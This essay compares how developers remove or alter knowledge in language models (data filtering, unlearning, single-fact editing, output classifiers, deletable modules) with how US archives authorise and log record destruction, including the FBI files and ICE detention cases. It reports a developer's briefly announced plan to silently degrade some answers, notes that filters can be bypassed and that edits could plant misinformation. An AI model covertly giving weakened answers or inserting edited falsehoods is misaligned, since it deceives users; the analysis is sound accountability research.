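# Auditing What Knowledge Is Removed from Deployed AI Models

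## How knowledge is removed from or changed in a model

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word-piece, or "token". The companies that build them can take knowledge out of a model, change it or block access to it, often without users noticing. Archives and records offices face a related problem with paper records, so they keep an account of what they destroyed, on whose authority and why. Whether a similar account could let people review and object to removals from AI models depends a good deal on what a removal technically is.

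Users may not be able to tell when a developer has limited a model's answers. On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. In one paragraph, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted in a blog post the next day, Anthropic wrote that the model would by design give worse answers to requests for help in building frontier language models, such as designing training pipelines or AI chips, and that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Users who asked about hacking or biology would see a notice and get an answer from an older model, but those who asked for help in building frontier models would get a reply that looked complete. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

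Researchers protested within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the replacement in an entry dated June 11. The section on safeguards now covers only the visible version, but the original wording survives in copies such as Willison's.

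None of this removed knowledge from Fable. Anthropic had named three possible methods: rewriting the user's prompt before the model processes it, adding "steering vectors" (fixed patterns of numbers) to the model's internal signals, and training a small set of weights to adjust its behaviour. "Removal" therefore covers any deliberate step that deletes, alters or blocks knowledge in a model. Much of the difficulty in accounting for removals comes from how different those steps are.

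### Why there is no entry to delete

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Developers set the weights by training. The model predicts the next token of some text, a formula (the "loss") measures how bad the prediction was, and the training program slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Because every document changes the same weights, a fact such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle has no separate entry that an engineer could delete.

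Facts have rough locations in a model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for them in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. They ran 1,000 factual statements through the model under three conditions: normally, with noise added to the subject's name so that the model tended to miss the right answer, and with the same noise but one internal signal restored to its clean value. If restoring a single signal brings back the right answer, that signal matters for recalling the fact. Some of the strongest effects came from the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring the contribution of the feed-forward parts of the network there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention, the part that moves information between words.

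Meng and colleagues model such a layer as an associative memory. Multiplying a matrix $W$ by a "key" (a pattern of numbers representing the subject) returns a "value" (a pattern representing what the model has stored about that subject). Because all the keys share one matrix, changing it to return a different value for one key may also change the values returned for others.

Models also store knowledge untidily, which complicates specifying what to remove. "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" are separate associations, so changing both takes two edits. A model can pick up things that nobody meant to include. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray French phrases in English documents.

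### Filtering the training data

*Position* (2026) argues that controlling a model's capabilities should be a separate goal from aligning its values. It groups the available controls by whether they act on the training data, the weights, or the system around the finished model. Data filtering acts on the training data, before the model has any knowledge to remove.

To filter pretraining data, a developer uses a classifier, usually a smaller model, to score each document for the unwanted content. The developer picks a threshold, drops every document above it, and trains the model from scratch on the rest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did this at Anthropic with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their most accurate classifier on test documents needed too much compute to run over the whole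 corpus, so they used one that needed less and scored nearly as well. They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, using the same number of examples for both.

Filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction in the model's margin over chance. Both descriptions are correct, but a record that gave only the 33% figure would make readers overestimate how much knowledge was removed. At the filtering threshold they chose, scores on tests of ordinary science, mathematics, prose and code did not drop significantly.

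Filters also throw out harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of its target with a precision of 44%. More than half of what it flagged was not hazardous biology, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. Rathi and Radford reduce this waste by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. They either let the model process the medical tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced the tokens with a blank marker. When they blanked out tokens for the largest model, an unfiltered model could match its medical ability with less than a 7,000th of the training compute. When they filtered whole documents, an unfiltered model needed about a 30th.

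### Unlearning

Filtering requires a new training run, which is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning instead changes the weights of an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The data whose influence should be removed is called the "forget set", and the data whose influence should remain is called the "retain set". Ideally, the resulting model is indistinguishable from one trained only on the retain set.

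Researchers often test unlearning methods on the *TOFU* benchmark. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then trained models on the result. Because the authors are fictional, the models could have learned about them only from this data. A method must then remove a model's knowledge of 2, 10 or 20 authors while preserving its knowledge of the rest.

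One of the methods they tried, gradient difference, goes back to a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues and shows the logic of the whole family. Write $w$ for the weights, $S_F$ for the forget set, $S_R$ for the retain set and $L(S, w)$ for the average loss on a set. The training program then minimises

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

The first term is the loss on the forget set with its sign reversed, so minimizing the total loss makes the model worse on that set. The second term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which keeps the model's answers there good. In practice, the method draws one random retain example for each forget example, so the computation is proportional to the amount of data to be forgotten.

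The forget term has no lower bound. If the model gives a token of the right answer a probability of 0.9, the loss on it is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep improving its score by making the forgotten answers less likely, even while the retained ones get worse. When Maini and colleagues used this method to remove ten invented authors from a model, its performance fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general world facts, so the damage was greatest on the material closest to the target. A related method left one model answering a question about an author's career with "running running running", a removal that any user would notice.

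To measure success, they tested statistically whether the unlearned model's answers differed from those of a model never trained on the forget set. None of the four methods they tried passed when the model had to forget just two authors. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, still lists gradient difference among the approaches that fall short on this benchmark, and *R-TOFU* (2025) uses it as a baseline for models that reason at length before answering. Newer methods do much better. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports a forgetting score of 77 out of 100 when the forget set is a tenth of the data, and a score of 72 for the abilities the model should keep. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, scored 2 and 54 when combined with a penalty for drifting from the original model. These scores measure a model's answers, and knowledge that no longer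 appears in the answers can remain in the weights.

### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing replaces a model's answer with a different one, while unlearning tries to erase the answer. In 2022, Meng and colleagues developed the best-known early editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), mainly to test their idea of where models store facts. In their example, they edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris.

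They begin by finding the key for the subject. They run short texts ending in "Space Needle" through the model and average the signal inside one middle layer at the last token of the name; call the result $k_*$. They then search for a value $v_*$ which, as that layer's output, makes the model complete the sentence with "Paris", with a penalty for disturbing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. Last, they change the layer's matrix $W$ once:

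$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the new answer and the stored one. $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the other keys in the layer and turns the change away from directions that other subjects rely on. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The name refers to the matrix added to $W$, which has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

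A toy example with invented numbers shows both the precision and the risk. Let a value have three entries, for Seattle, Rome and Paris. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), for which $W$ returns (1, 0, 0), meaning Seattle. The Colosseum has the key (0, 1), for which $W$ returns (0, 1, 0), meaning Rome. If $C$ is the identity matrix, $\Lambda$ is (−1, 0, 1), which subtracts Seattle and adds Paris. After the update, the Space Needle's key returns (0, 0, 1) and the Colosseum's key still returns Rome. But a landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) is also affected, because its key overlaps with the Space Needle's. Its output changes from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 0.8, 0.6), which moves 0.6 from Seattle to Paris. A record of the requested edit would not include this change.

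In 7,500 tests, GPT-2 XL gave the edited answer a higher probability than the original essentially every time, and in 96% of cases when the question was rephrased. For neighbouring subjects, which the edit should not have affected, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. A more worrying result for users is that edits can be hard to notice, because the model generates other details that fit them. After Meng and colleagues changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model produced text with two claims they had not inserted, that Curie worked with "a fellow physician" and that he was famous for inventing the first vaccine.

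ROME edits one fact at a time, and its developers did not intend it for large-scale use. It is now mostly a research tool. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applies it to moral judgements, still largely on GPT-2 XL. Other work changes what a model treats as true by training it further on invented documents written as if the new "fact" were true. According to Anthropic's summary of a study from October 2025, this only sometimes implants what look like genuine beliefs.

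### Filters around the model

An output filter blocks or replaces content the developer does not want to let through, without changing the model's weights. The filter is software around the model that inspects the request, the answer or both.

Fable 5 works this way for most of its restricted subjects. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use at launch, but differs in its safeguards. Classifiers screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model through its answers, and, since the reversal in June, work on frontier AI development. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers and the user gets a notice naming it. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal by default, with a code for the category.

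A user of Fable and a user of Mythos can put the same question to identical weights and get answers of very different quality. Removals made by a filter are easy to reverse. They are also easy to log, because each one is a separate event in ordinary software. In one sense they are the weakest kind of removal, because the knowledge is still in the model and anyone who gets past the filter can reach it.

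### Knowledge in removable parts

Some recent designs assign a subject to a specific part of the model during training, to try to make knowledge of that subject closer to an entry that can be deleted.

Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, reserved a small share of a model's components for the subject they wanted to remove. Text labelled as belonging to that subject updated only the reserved components, while the model learned from other labelled text with those components switched off. Text without a clear label updated all components. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. In a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target, this gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering the training data did, but it needed about 6% more compute for the same general performance. Restoring biology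 knowledge to its normal level took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million after RMU, a standard unlearning method.

The method works partly because unlabelled biology text also mostly updates the reserved components once they start to specialise, so the developer does not need to find every relevant document. This is an advantage over filtering, where the model trains on whatever the classifier misses.

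The successor, from the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, is GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules). In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each sensitive subject its own module, a small group of extra neurons in every feed-forward layer. When the model trains on a virology text, it predicts with its general weights and its virology module together, but training updates mainly or only the module. On general text, they occasionally switch on a module at random so that ordinary performance does not depend on which modules are present. Deleting a module after training removes the model's knowledge of that subject.

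The researchers tested GRAM on a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering, which means never training on the data, and was about as resistant to further training meant to restore the knowledge. After an unlearning method was used instead, the model recovered almost all the knowledge it had lost. GRAM performed about as well as filtering across seven model sizes, up to 5 billion weights. The gap between having a module and lacking it, measured in equivalent training compute, widened with model size, although larger models were still better at the deleted subject than smaller ones in absolute terms. When half the data had its labels removed, GRAM removed more knowledge than filtering did.

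Each module has a label, and deleting one is a single identifiable act, about as close as a language model gets to deleting a file. The same design would also let a developer serve versions with different knowledge under one product name, since four modules allow sixteen combinations from a single training run. Roland and colleagues propose this, with more knowledge for trusted users. Two customers would not know that they were using different versions unless the developer told them.

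It is unclear how far the results carry over to commercial models. The tests measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks, and turning a GRAM model into a working assistant is still an open problem. Anthropic concedes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

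### Who asks for removals

Privacy was the original motive for much of the research on unlearning. Maini and colleagues consider a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and does not want a chatbot to answer questions about them. European data-protection law addresses this situation with its "right to be forgotten". The researchers expect such requests to concern people who are rarely mentioned in the training data, where removal should do less damage. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to forget someone as widely known as a former president.

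Copyright holders ask for something similar, though some distrust the offer. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) reports a warning to musicians from Chris Castle of the site MusicTechPolicy. Castle argues that a contract promising to "remove" works from future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten them. "Remove" can mean excluding works from future training or making an existing model forget them, and the two promises require different evidence.

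Developers themselves usually request the removal of dangerous knowledge. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's own safety policy as the reason for their filter. Fable's hidden weakening had a less familiar purpose, to avoid speeding up other AI developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Critics saw a commercial motive. One of them, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was obstructing elsewhere. Both explanations fit the same technical change, so a description of the method alone would not settle whether the removal was justified.

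Correcting errors is the most benign reason to edit a model. Meng and colleagues hoped that editing a wrong fact directly would save the energy needed for retraining. They also warned that the same tool could insert misinformation or bias. A government or owner with a political interest in some answer would need no other tool. This is evidence that politically motivated editing is possible, but not a documented case of it.

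### What developers disclose about models in use

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories do some basic data filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Shilov and colleagues add Anthropic to the list. Such disclosures may not show what was removed. Anthropic describes using "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" on the training data for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but does not name the subjects it filtered out, if any. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the weapons filter from their experiment was later used for a commercial model.

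Output filters are much better documented. Anthropic states that it has deployed classifiers against chemical and biological misuse with all its recent frontier models. For Fable, it also describes what happens in each product when a filter triggers.

Anthropic has announced interventions inside a running model, Fable. It said it used methods "such as" prompt modification, steering vectors or fine-tuning, so it is unclear which it used. Willison believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. Anthropic says it has not applied the GRAM method to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

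No documentation shows whether any developer has used unlearning or a ROME-style edit on a publicly deployed model, but that does not mean none has. Fable's hidden weakening became known because Anthropic disclosed it on one page of a 319-page document, not because a user noticed it.

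## How archives and records offices authorise and document destruction

A US federal agency must ask the National Archives for permission to destroy its records, and members of the public can object before any are destroyed. The Federal Records Act sets this rule for government agencies only, so it does not cover a private developer's models. But its history shows what outsiders can prove when officials must record their reasons for destroying something, and how officials get round the rules.

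### Why agencies destroy most of what they produce

By 1980 the federal government was producing about seven million cubic feet of records a year, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) alone some 400,000 pages a day. These figures come from *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster* (Greene, 1980), a ruling that stopped the FBI from destroying its files. *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case* (Steinwall, 1986) quotes the bureau's former head of records as saying that headquarters was filling about one filing cabinet a day. Keeping all these records would be very expensive, and researchers would struggle to find anything in them.

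Archivists appraise records, which means deciding which have lasting value and which an agency may destroy. They usually appraise whole classes, such as payroll files or accident reports, rather than single documents, and set how long the agency keeps each class and what happens to it afterwards. The resulting list is called a retention schedule. When the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, approves a schedule, the agency gains disposal authority, a standing permission to destroy each class when its retention period ends. The legal test is whether the records have enough "administrative, legal, research, or other value" to justify keeping them. Agencies have no other lawful way to destroy records, as the appeal judges Wald, Ginsburg and Van Pelt (1983) stressed in *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. William H. Webster*.

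Approval does not prove that anyone examined a disposal request closely. Until 1970, a joint committee of Congress made the final decision on these requests. According to Wald and colleagues, Congress gave the job to the archives after the committee's members admitted that for years they had no idea what they were approving.

### One schedule from request to approval

In October 2015, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains immigrants, asked for authority to dispose of eleven kinds of detainee records. It proposed to keep one kind, detainee escape reports, which describe successful escapes from custody, for seven years. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2021) traces what happened to these reports and to five more sensitive kinds of records.

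ICE initially offered to keep its files on deaths in detention permanently. An appraiser at the National Archives thought that was too long and suggested about 50 years, arguing that the files did not document significant actions of officials, citizens' legal rights or "the national experience". ICE then cut the period to 20 years. The National Archives is supposed to restrain agencies that want to destroy too much, but here its appraiser recommended keeping the files for less time than the agency had proposed.

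In June 2017 the appraiser recommended approval in a four-page memorandum. He or she dismissed the escape reports and four of the other disputed classes as having "little or no research value", but gave no view on the research value of the sexual abuse and assault files.

The archives published a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, on July 14, 2017, and invited comments. They received about 25,000, most supporting a petition from the American Civil Liberties Union. Twenty-eight members of Congress wrote that future scholars and legislators would need the records to understand how the country had treated immigrants. In response, the archives lengthened several retention periods and set separate rules for two overlapping sets of death files. One ICE office would keep its set permanently, while another could destroy its set after 20 years.

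A second notice followed in June 2019. Two professors at Durham University in England submitted their research paper, based on freedom-of-information requests to detention centres, and pointed out that ICE now wanted to destroy the same kind of documents. A group of New York archivists objected to replacing originals with summaries, because summaries lose the "inclusive perspectives" of everyone involved. The archives replied that their policy ranked records of high-level decisions above such perspectives. On research value, they said only that they expected researchers to use the records in the near term, "rather than many years into the future".

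The Archivist approved the schedule in December 2019. None of the comments had argued that the escape reports mattered to research, and the schedule kept the seven-year period ICE had proposed.

### What happens when the time is up

The public part of the process ends with the approval. After keeping an escape report for seven years, ICE can destroy it without seeking approval again.

Under ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, an office should destroy records only with authorisation. It should postpone destruction while a lawsuit or investigation is under way or likely. It should destroy the records completely and document that it has done so.

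A suspension of this kind is called a legal hold, and it overrides the schedule. In 1975, a Senate resolution stopped the FBI from destroying certain field office files, and the ban lasted until August 1977. When destruction resumed that October, the field offices still had to keep records involved in litigation. Greene noted, however, that by 1980 the FBI was observing several holds voluntarily and could end them whenever it liked. Holds also depend on clerks knowing about them. The FBI's office in Mobile, Alabama, destroyed files after the writer John Rosenberg had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The FBI blamed human error.

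Whoever destroys the records commonly signs a certificate of destruction stating what they destroyed, when and how. The office then makes an entry in its disposal log. An invented entry for the escape reports might read: "Detainee escape reports, 2012, two boxes; destroyed March 3, 2020, under schedule DAA-0567-2015-0013; approved by the records officer." The entry contains no details of any escape, but a historian who finds it knows that the reports existed, that they are gone and which decision to question.

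Destroying records for the benefit of the person they describe can also leave a public trace. For example, the FBI requested authority, under a stipulation and court order, to dispose of its files on a single arrest and detention in 1981, and the request form is still public (National Archives, 1985).

An official who wilfully and unlawfully destroys records filed in a federal office can be imprisoned for up to three years, and can also lose their post if they had custody of the records.

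### Who should choose, and by what test

The procedure does not define what makes a record worth keeping, and archivists have disagreed about that for a century. Hilary Jenkinson, of Britain's Public Record Office, argued in *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922) that archivists should not select records at all. In his view, records are good evidence because officials made and kept them to do their work, with no thought of historians. An archivist who picks among them lets a historian's interests shape the evidence, so the office that made the records should decide which to destroy. The obvious objection is that officials there may want to destroy records that reflect badly on them.

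In 1956, T. R. Schellenberg of the US National Archives argued that archivists should choose which records to keep. He separated a record's primary value, to the agency that made it, from its secondary value to everyone else. Secondary value can be evidential, showing how the agency was organised and what it did, or informational, covering the people, places and events the agency dealt with. An ICE file on a detainee in isolation has evidential value because it shows how ICE used isolation, and informational value because it contains information about the detainee. Schellenberg ranked the government's needs above those of scholars and the public. Steinwall argues that this ranking, together with the habit of relying on agencies' descriptions of their own files, biased archivists towards what administrators found useful.

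From the early 1990s, the Canadian archivist Terry Cook argued that archivists should first study what an institution does and how its work affects citizens, and only then look for the records that best document this. Someone following Cook would probably have given the New York archivists' objection more weight than the National Archives did, because it concerned the people affected by the institution's work.

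Verne Harris, a South African archivist, was more sceptical about what any method could achieve. In *The Archival Sliver* (2002), he argued that archives hold only a sliver of what happened and that power helps determine which sliver survives. South Africa's apartheid government had destroyed security files on a large scale before it left office. Leonard Rapport, who spent 35 years at the US National Archives, took the modest view that the best appraisal is the one that "does the least harm".

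These theories would select different records, and a court cannot determine which theory is right. Judges can review whether officials considered what the law required them to consider, which was the deciding question in both disputes below.

### The FBI files

In 1946 the FBI obtained standing permission to destroy closed files from its field offices, on the theory that headquarters held the same information in duplicates or reports. The archives had little means of checking this because J. Edgar Hoover, the bureau's director until 1972, did not let outsiders see raw files. Greene found that no archives employee saw one in over thirty years. Steinwall corrects this slightly, noting that in 1945 and 1946 archivists looked at a few files chosen by the FBI. In 1975 and 1976 the bureau asked to destroy more field office files. The archives promptly agreed to both requests, the longer of which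 ran to about 150 words.

By then people had reasons to be suspicious. In 1971 the press had published stories based on files that burglars took from an FBI office in Pennsylvania. A stronger Freedom of Information Act then let citizens request files themselves. The historian Harold Fruchtbaum compared headquarters files on the Rosenberg spy case with field office files released under the Act and found the field office material richer. The archives made their own comparison in 1978 with 76 field office files that FBI staff had picked, and concluded that these files were not worth keeping permanently.

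In June 1979 a group of historians, journalists and campaigners sued, including the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, and the two sons of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. In January 1980, after a hearing, Greene ordered the destruction to stop. The evidence showed that surveillance logs, wiretap records and informants' own words normally stayed in the field offices, while headquarters received summaries. The field files on a subject were typically four or five times as bulky as those at headquarters. Archives staff testified that they could judge such files without seeing any, which Greene called "wholly incredible". This was also a departure from normal practice. Bradsher and Ambacher write that archivists check an agency's description of a series by looking at the first file, the last, and several from the middle.

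The government appealed, arguing among other things that the disposal laws were housekeeping rules for its own benefit, which private citizens could not enforce. Wald and colleagues rejected that argument in 1983 but upheld the rest of Greene's ruling only in part. They found no legal duty to inspect files, but they held that the archives had to examine each schedule critically and that both the FBI and the archives had to give reasons a court could review.

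The 1975 and 1976 schedules failed completely. The first said little more than that the files no longer had enough value to keep, which the judges described as parroting part of the legal test. The second said that headquarters had originals, duplicates or summaries, without explaining which files got which treatment or why a summary was enough. A longer schedule from 1977 did better. Greene had thought its five criteria for permanent files too vague, but the appeal judges accepted them. They faulted the schedule on three narrower points:

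- It ignored the legal rights of people the FBI had investigated.
- It gave no reason for destroying "transitory" documents such as teletypes and memoranda.
- It exempted 18 categories of file from its general rules without explanation.

The judges also disagreed about motive. The FBI had made its 1975 request within two months of the new information law taking effect, and officials had discussed the law repeatedly while drafting the 1977 schedule. Greene inferred an improper bias towards destruction, though he thought the officials probably only wanted to save themselves work. The appeal judges saw nothing wrong with record-keepers considering a law that would add to their workload, unless there was some sign that this had led them to schedule the destruction of files they should have kept. The objectors could prove from the paperwork that the FBI had given no adequate reasons, but they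 could not prove that its motives were improper.

Greene had also ordered a proper appraisal. The National Archives and Records Service's *Appraisal of the Records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1981) describes how a team of 17 sampled a collection of about 25 million case files, filling roughly 300,000 cubic feet, and examined nearly 18,000 of them in detail. This time the archivists chose the files themselves. To catch anything important that the sampling missed, they also wrote to some 600 scholars and compiled a list of about 4,000 exceptional cases. *The FBI Records Appraisal* (Bradsher, 1988) calls it the most extensive and expensive appraisal that federal archivists had carried out.

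Only 26.5% of the sampled files had any research potential, so the plaintiffs' request that the archives keep every FBI file looks excessive. When the team compared field office files with their headquarters counterparts, 60% of the pairs got the same rating and the headquarters file usually rated higher in the rest, which partly supports the FBI's old claim. But the plan still made about 50,000 cubic feet of files permanent, and more than half of that came from the field offices, whose closed files the FBI had been allowed to destroy since 1946. The court accepted the final schedule in September 1986, more than seven years after the lawsuit began.

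### The detention records in court

The FBI case shaped the challenge to the ICE schedule. In 2020 Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, and other plaintiffs sued the National Archives, giving seven reasons why its approval of the schedule was unlawful. Judge Amit Mehta found two of them sufficient: the archives had failed to evaluate the records' research value and to answer significant public comments about it.

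The archives' own appraisal policy supported much of the plaintiffs' case. Under that policy, staff first address how significant the records are for research. They also need to consider how people use the records now and try to infer how people will use them later. The memorandum on the ICE schedule contained no such analysis. The archives argued that research value was one factor among many and that they did not have to explain each factor in public. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said it might have agreed if nobody had raised the point. But because thousands of people had raised it, the court said, the archives had to respond with reasons, and their line about near-term use stated a conclusion without giving reasons for it.

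Mehta's *Order* (2021), dated March 12, cancelled the approval for five classes of record and returned them to the archives for further consideration.

| Class of record | ICE's proposal, 2015 | Approved, 2019 | Court, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse and assault files | 20 years | 25 years | Approval cancelled |
| Death review files | Permanent | One office's set permanent, the other's 20 years | Approval of the 20-year set cancelled |
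| Isolation ("segregation") case files | 3 years | 7 years | Approval cancelled |
| Records of calls to a detention hotline | 5 years | 7 years | Approval cancelled |
| Weekly detention monitoring reports | 3 years | 3 years | Approval cancelled |
| Escape reports | 7 years | 7 years | Approval stands |

The escape reports and the isolation files were both judged to have "little or no research value", without explanation. The approval for the escape reports survived, but the one for the isolation files did not, because people had written in about those files. I think this is the most important detail in the case for anyone designing a similar system. An unexplained assertion can be lawful until somebody objects to it, so the public needs to hear about a proposal in time to object, and in enough detail to see what is at stake.

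As a warning, the judge also cited a guide by the archives' own San Francisco branch to immigration records from the era of the Chinese Exclusion Act. According to the guide, many sought-after files no longer exist because officials fifty years earlier saw little or no value in them. Some were destroyed because the immigration service wrongly believed it had the same information elsewhere, much as the FBI did with its field offices. The archives had given the same justification for four of the disputed classes of ICE records, so Mehta told them to consider what the original documents contained that the summaries left out.

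The plaintiffs won without having to show what was in any particular detainee's file. They needed the schedule, the memorandum, the appraisal policy, the comments and the archives' replies, all of which the process had produced. However, the ruling did not require the archives to keep anything permanently, and it left them free to approve destruction again with better reasons. A group of organisations soon cited the ruling in a May 2021 letter, on the website of the American Historical Association (2021), opposing a similar schedule from Customs and Border Protection.

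### Where the system fails

Reviews are slow. The ICE schedule took four years to approve. Under a 1969 plan, the FBI was supposed to list the specific files it would keep, but it returned an incomplete list seven years later. More than a year after Greene's first order, the government had taken no significant steps to carry it out. The archives sought Congress's advice on the 1977 schedule, but as far as the appeal judges could tell, Congress never answered.

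Vague schedules are harder to spot because they look like compliance. The 1975 and 1976 schedules did not mention the FBI's nearly 200 categories of file, and the appeal judges thought the instructions were broad enough to justify either destroying records wholesale or keeping whatever suited the bureau. Schedules also stay in force for a long time. As of April 2026, the National Archives still marks parts of a 1985 FBI schedule as active, and it leaves users to check that an item has not lapsed.

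The worst failures involve destruction that never appears on a retention schedule. Steinwall describes how Hoover had FBI agents use coloured paper for memos that headquarters would destroy at once, while only those on white paper went into the permanent files. A 1966 memo explained how to get approval for illegal break-ins. The agent made the request in a memo labelled "Do Not File", then wrote an informal note that it had been approved, which the office destroyed after a superior had seen it. For years the FBI also routinely destroyed photographs, sound recordings and charts because it assumed they were not records. After Hoover died, the attorney general ordered the director's office sealed, but about 35 drawers of personal files were destroyed anyway. Outsiders could not have learned of any of this from a retention schedule, and it came out through leaks, congressional inquiries and information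 requests.

Even lawful destruction can be poorly documented. An archives official testified that about 710,000 cubic feet of FBI field office material had been destroyed between October 1976 and September 1978. That is more than twice what the field offices were estimated to hold in 1979, and the Senate's ban was in force for much of the period. A detailed disposal log would have shown whether the figure was right.

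The National Archives' own papers from the FBI appraisal have a similar gap. Its *Request for Records Disposition Authority* for these papers lists 20 feet of sheets on which archivists recorded their judgement of each sampled file. A database preserves most of what was on the sheets, but not the reviewers' comments. A cover note from November 2023 describes the sheets as "presumed destroyed by the agency", which here means the National Archives.

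## The case for appraising and logging removals as archives do

Many people now look things up by asking a language model. If a developer removes a subject from a widely used model, all its users lose a source on that subject at once, and few will notice, because the model still answers fluently. On the archival view, a removal is a decision to take something out of a shared source of knowledge. Whoever makes it should have the authority to do so, write down the reason, and keep a lasting record of the removal.

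The authority gives objectors somebody to address. Outsiders can check a reason written at the time against later evidence, but one written after a complaint may be just a defence. The record has to last because the people who care about a removal may come forward years later, as the historians of the FBI did. Like the plaintiffs in the detention-records case, people outside an AI company would have to rely on its paperwork, because they usually cannot inspect a model's weights and could not interpret them anyway.

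This argument grew up around training data and has only recently reached finished models.

### Filtering as appraisal

Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, compared how archivists and machine-learning researchers collect material about people. At the Hoover archives in Stanford, California, selection has four stages. A mission statement defines the subjects to cover, and a collection policy specifies what archivists look for and where. Archivists then judge whether a set of sources is rare, authentic and valuable enough to collect. Finally, staff review it by folder or document and may discard items that are irrelevant or too private. Archivists keep records of these decisions for later generations. Jo and Gebru called such layers of review "unheard of" in machine learning and recommended that research teams record what they add to or select out of a dataset.

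Jo and Gebru's test case was WebText, the dataset OpenAI used to train GPT-2. OpenAI's researchers gathered eight million documents by following links from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. They left out Wikipedia, which would have complicated their tests, and used a blocklist to skip forums with "sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content". Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement that would have made the dataset's limits public. It mentions the upvote rule and the missing Wikipedia articles, then describes WebText as otherwise "completely non-interventionist". It omits the blocklist, probably the exclusion people would most want to contest. Even two researchers arguing for better records left it out, so a removal record needs fixed fields, not just a free-form statement.

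*An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) treats filtering as appraisal, because a developer who filters a dataset decides which texts are worth keeping. Its best evidence that this involves more than engineering is C4, a popular dataset of web pages. C4's creators dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad words". A later investigation found that the list did a poor job of removing harmful language and also removed a disproportionate amount of text that mentioned sexual minorities or was in African American or Hispanic-aligned English. Filters for "quality", which often favour text resembling Wikipedia, have also selected against writing from poorer, less educated and rural areas. The stated aims were to exclude offensive language and bad writing, so a record of the aims alone would not have shown these effects.

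Desai and colleagues therefore ask developers to document how and why they excluded material, even when they cannot share the data. Their comparison of four datasets suggests that this is feasible at scale. For WebText, OpenAI published a list of the most common web domains but no full documentation. The Pile's creators mostly documented toxic language instead of filtering it, and explained why they left out some sources. BigScience, a workshop of more than 1,000 researchers, built a public search tool for its 59-language dataset, ROOTS. The Allen Institute for AI released the code behind Dolma, the largest of the four at 5.4 terabytes, and invites people to request the removal of their personal information. The three better-documented datasets all came from non-profit or volunteer groups. Four cases are weak evidence, but the pattern fits Jo and Gebru's warning that commercial projects have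 an incentive to keep data proprietary.

Some archivists also annotate offensive material instead of removing it, which a filter cannot do. They first consult experts and members of the groups the material insults.

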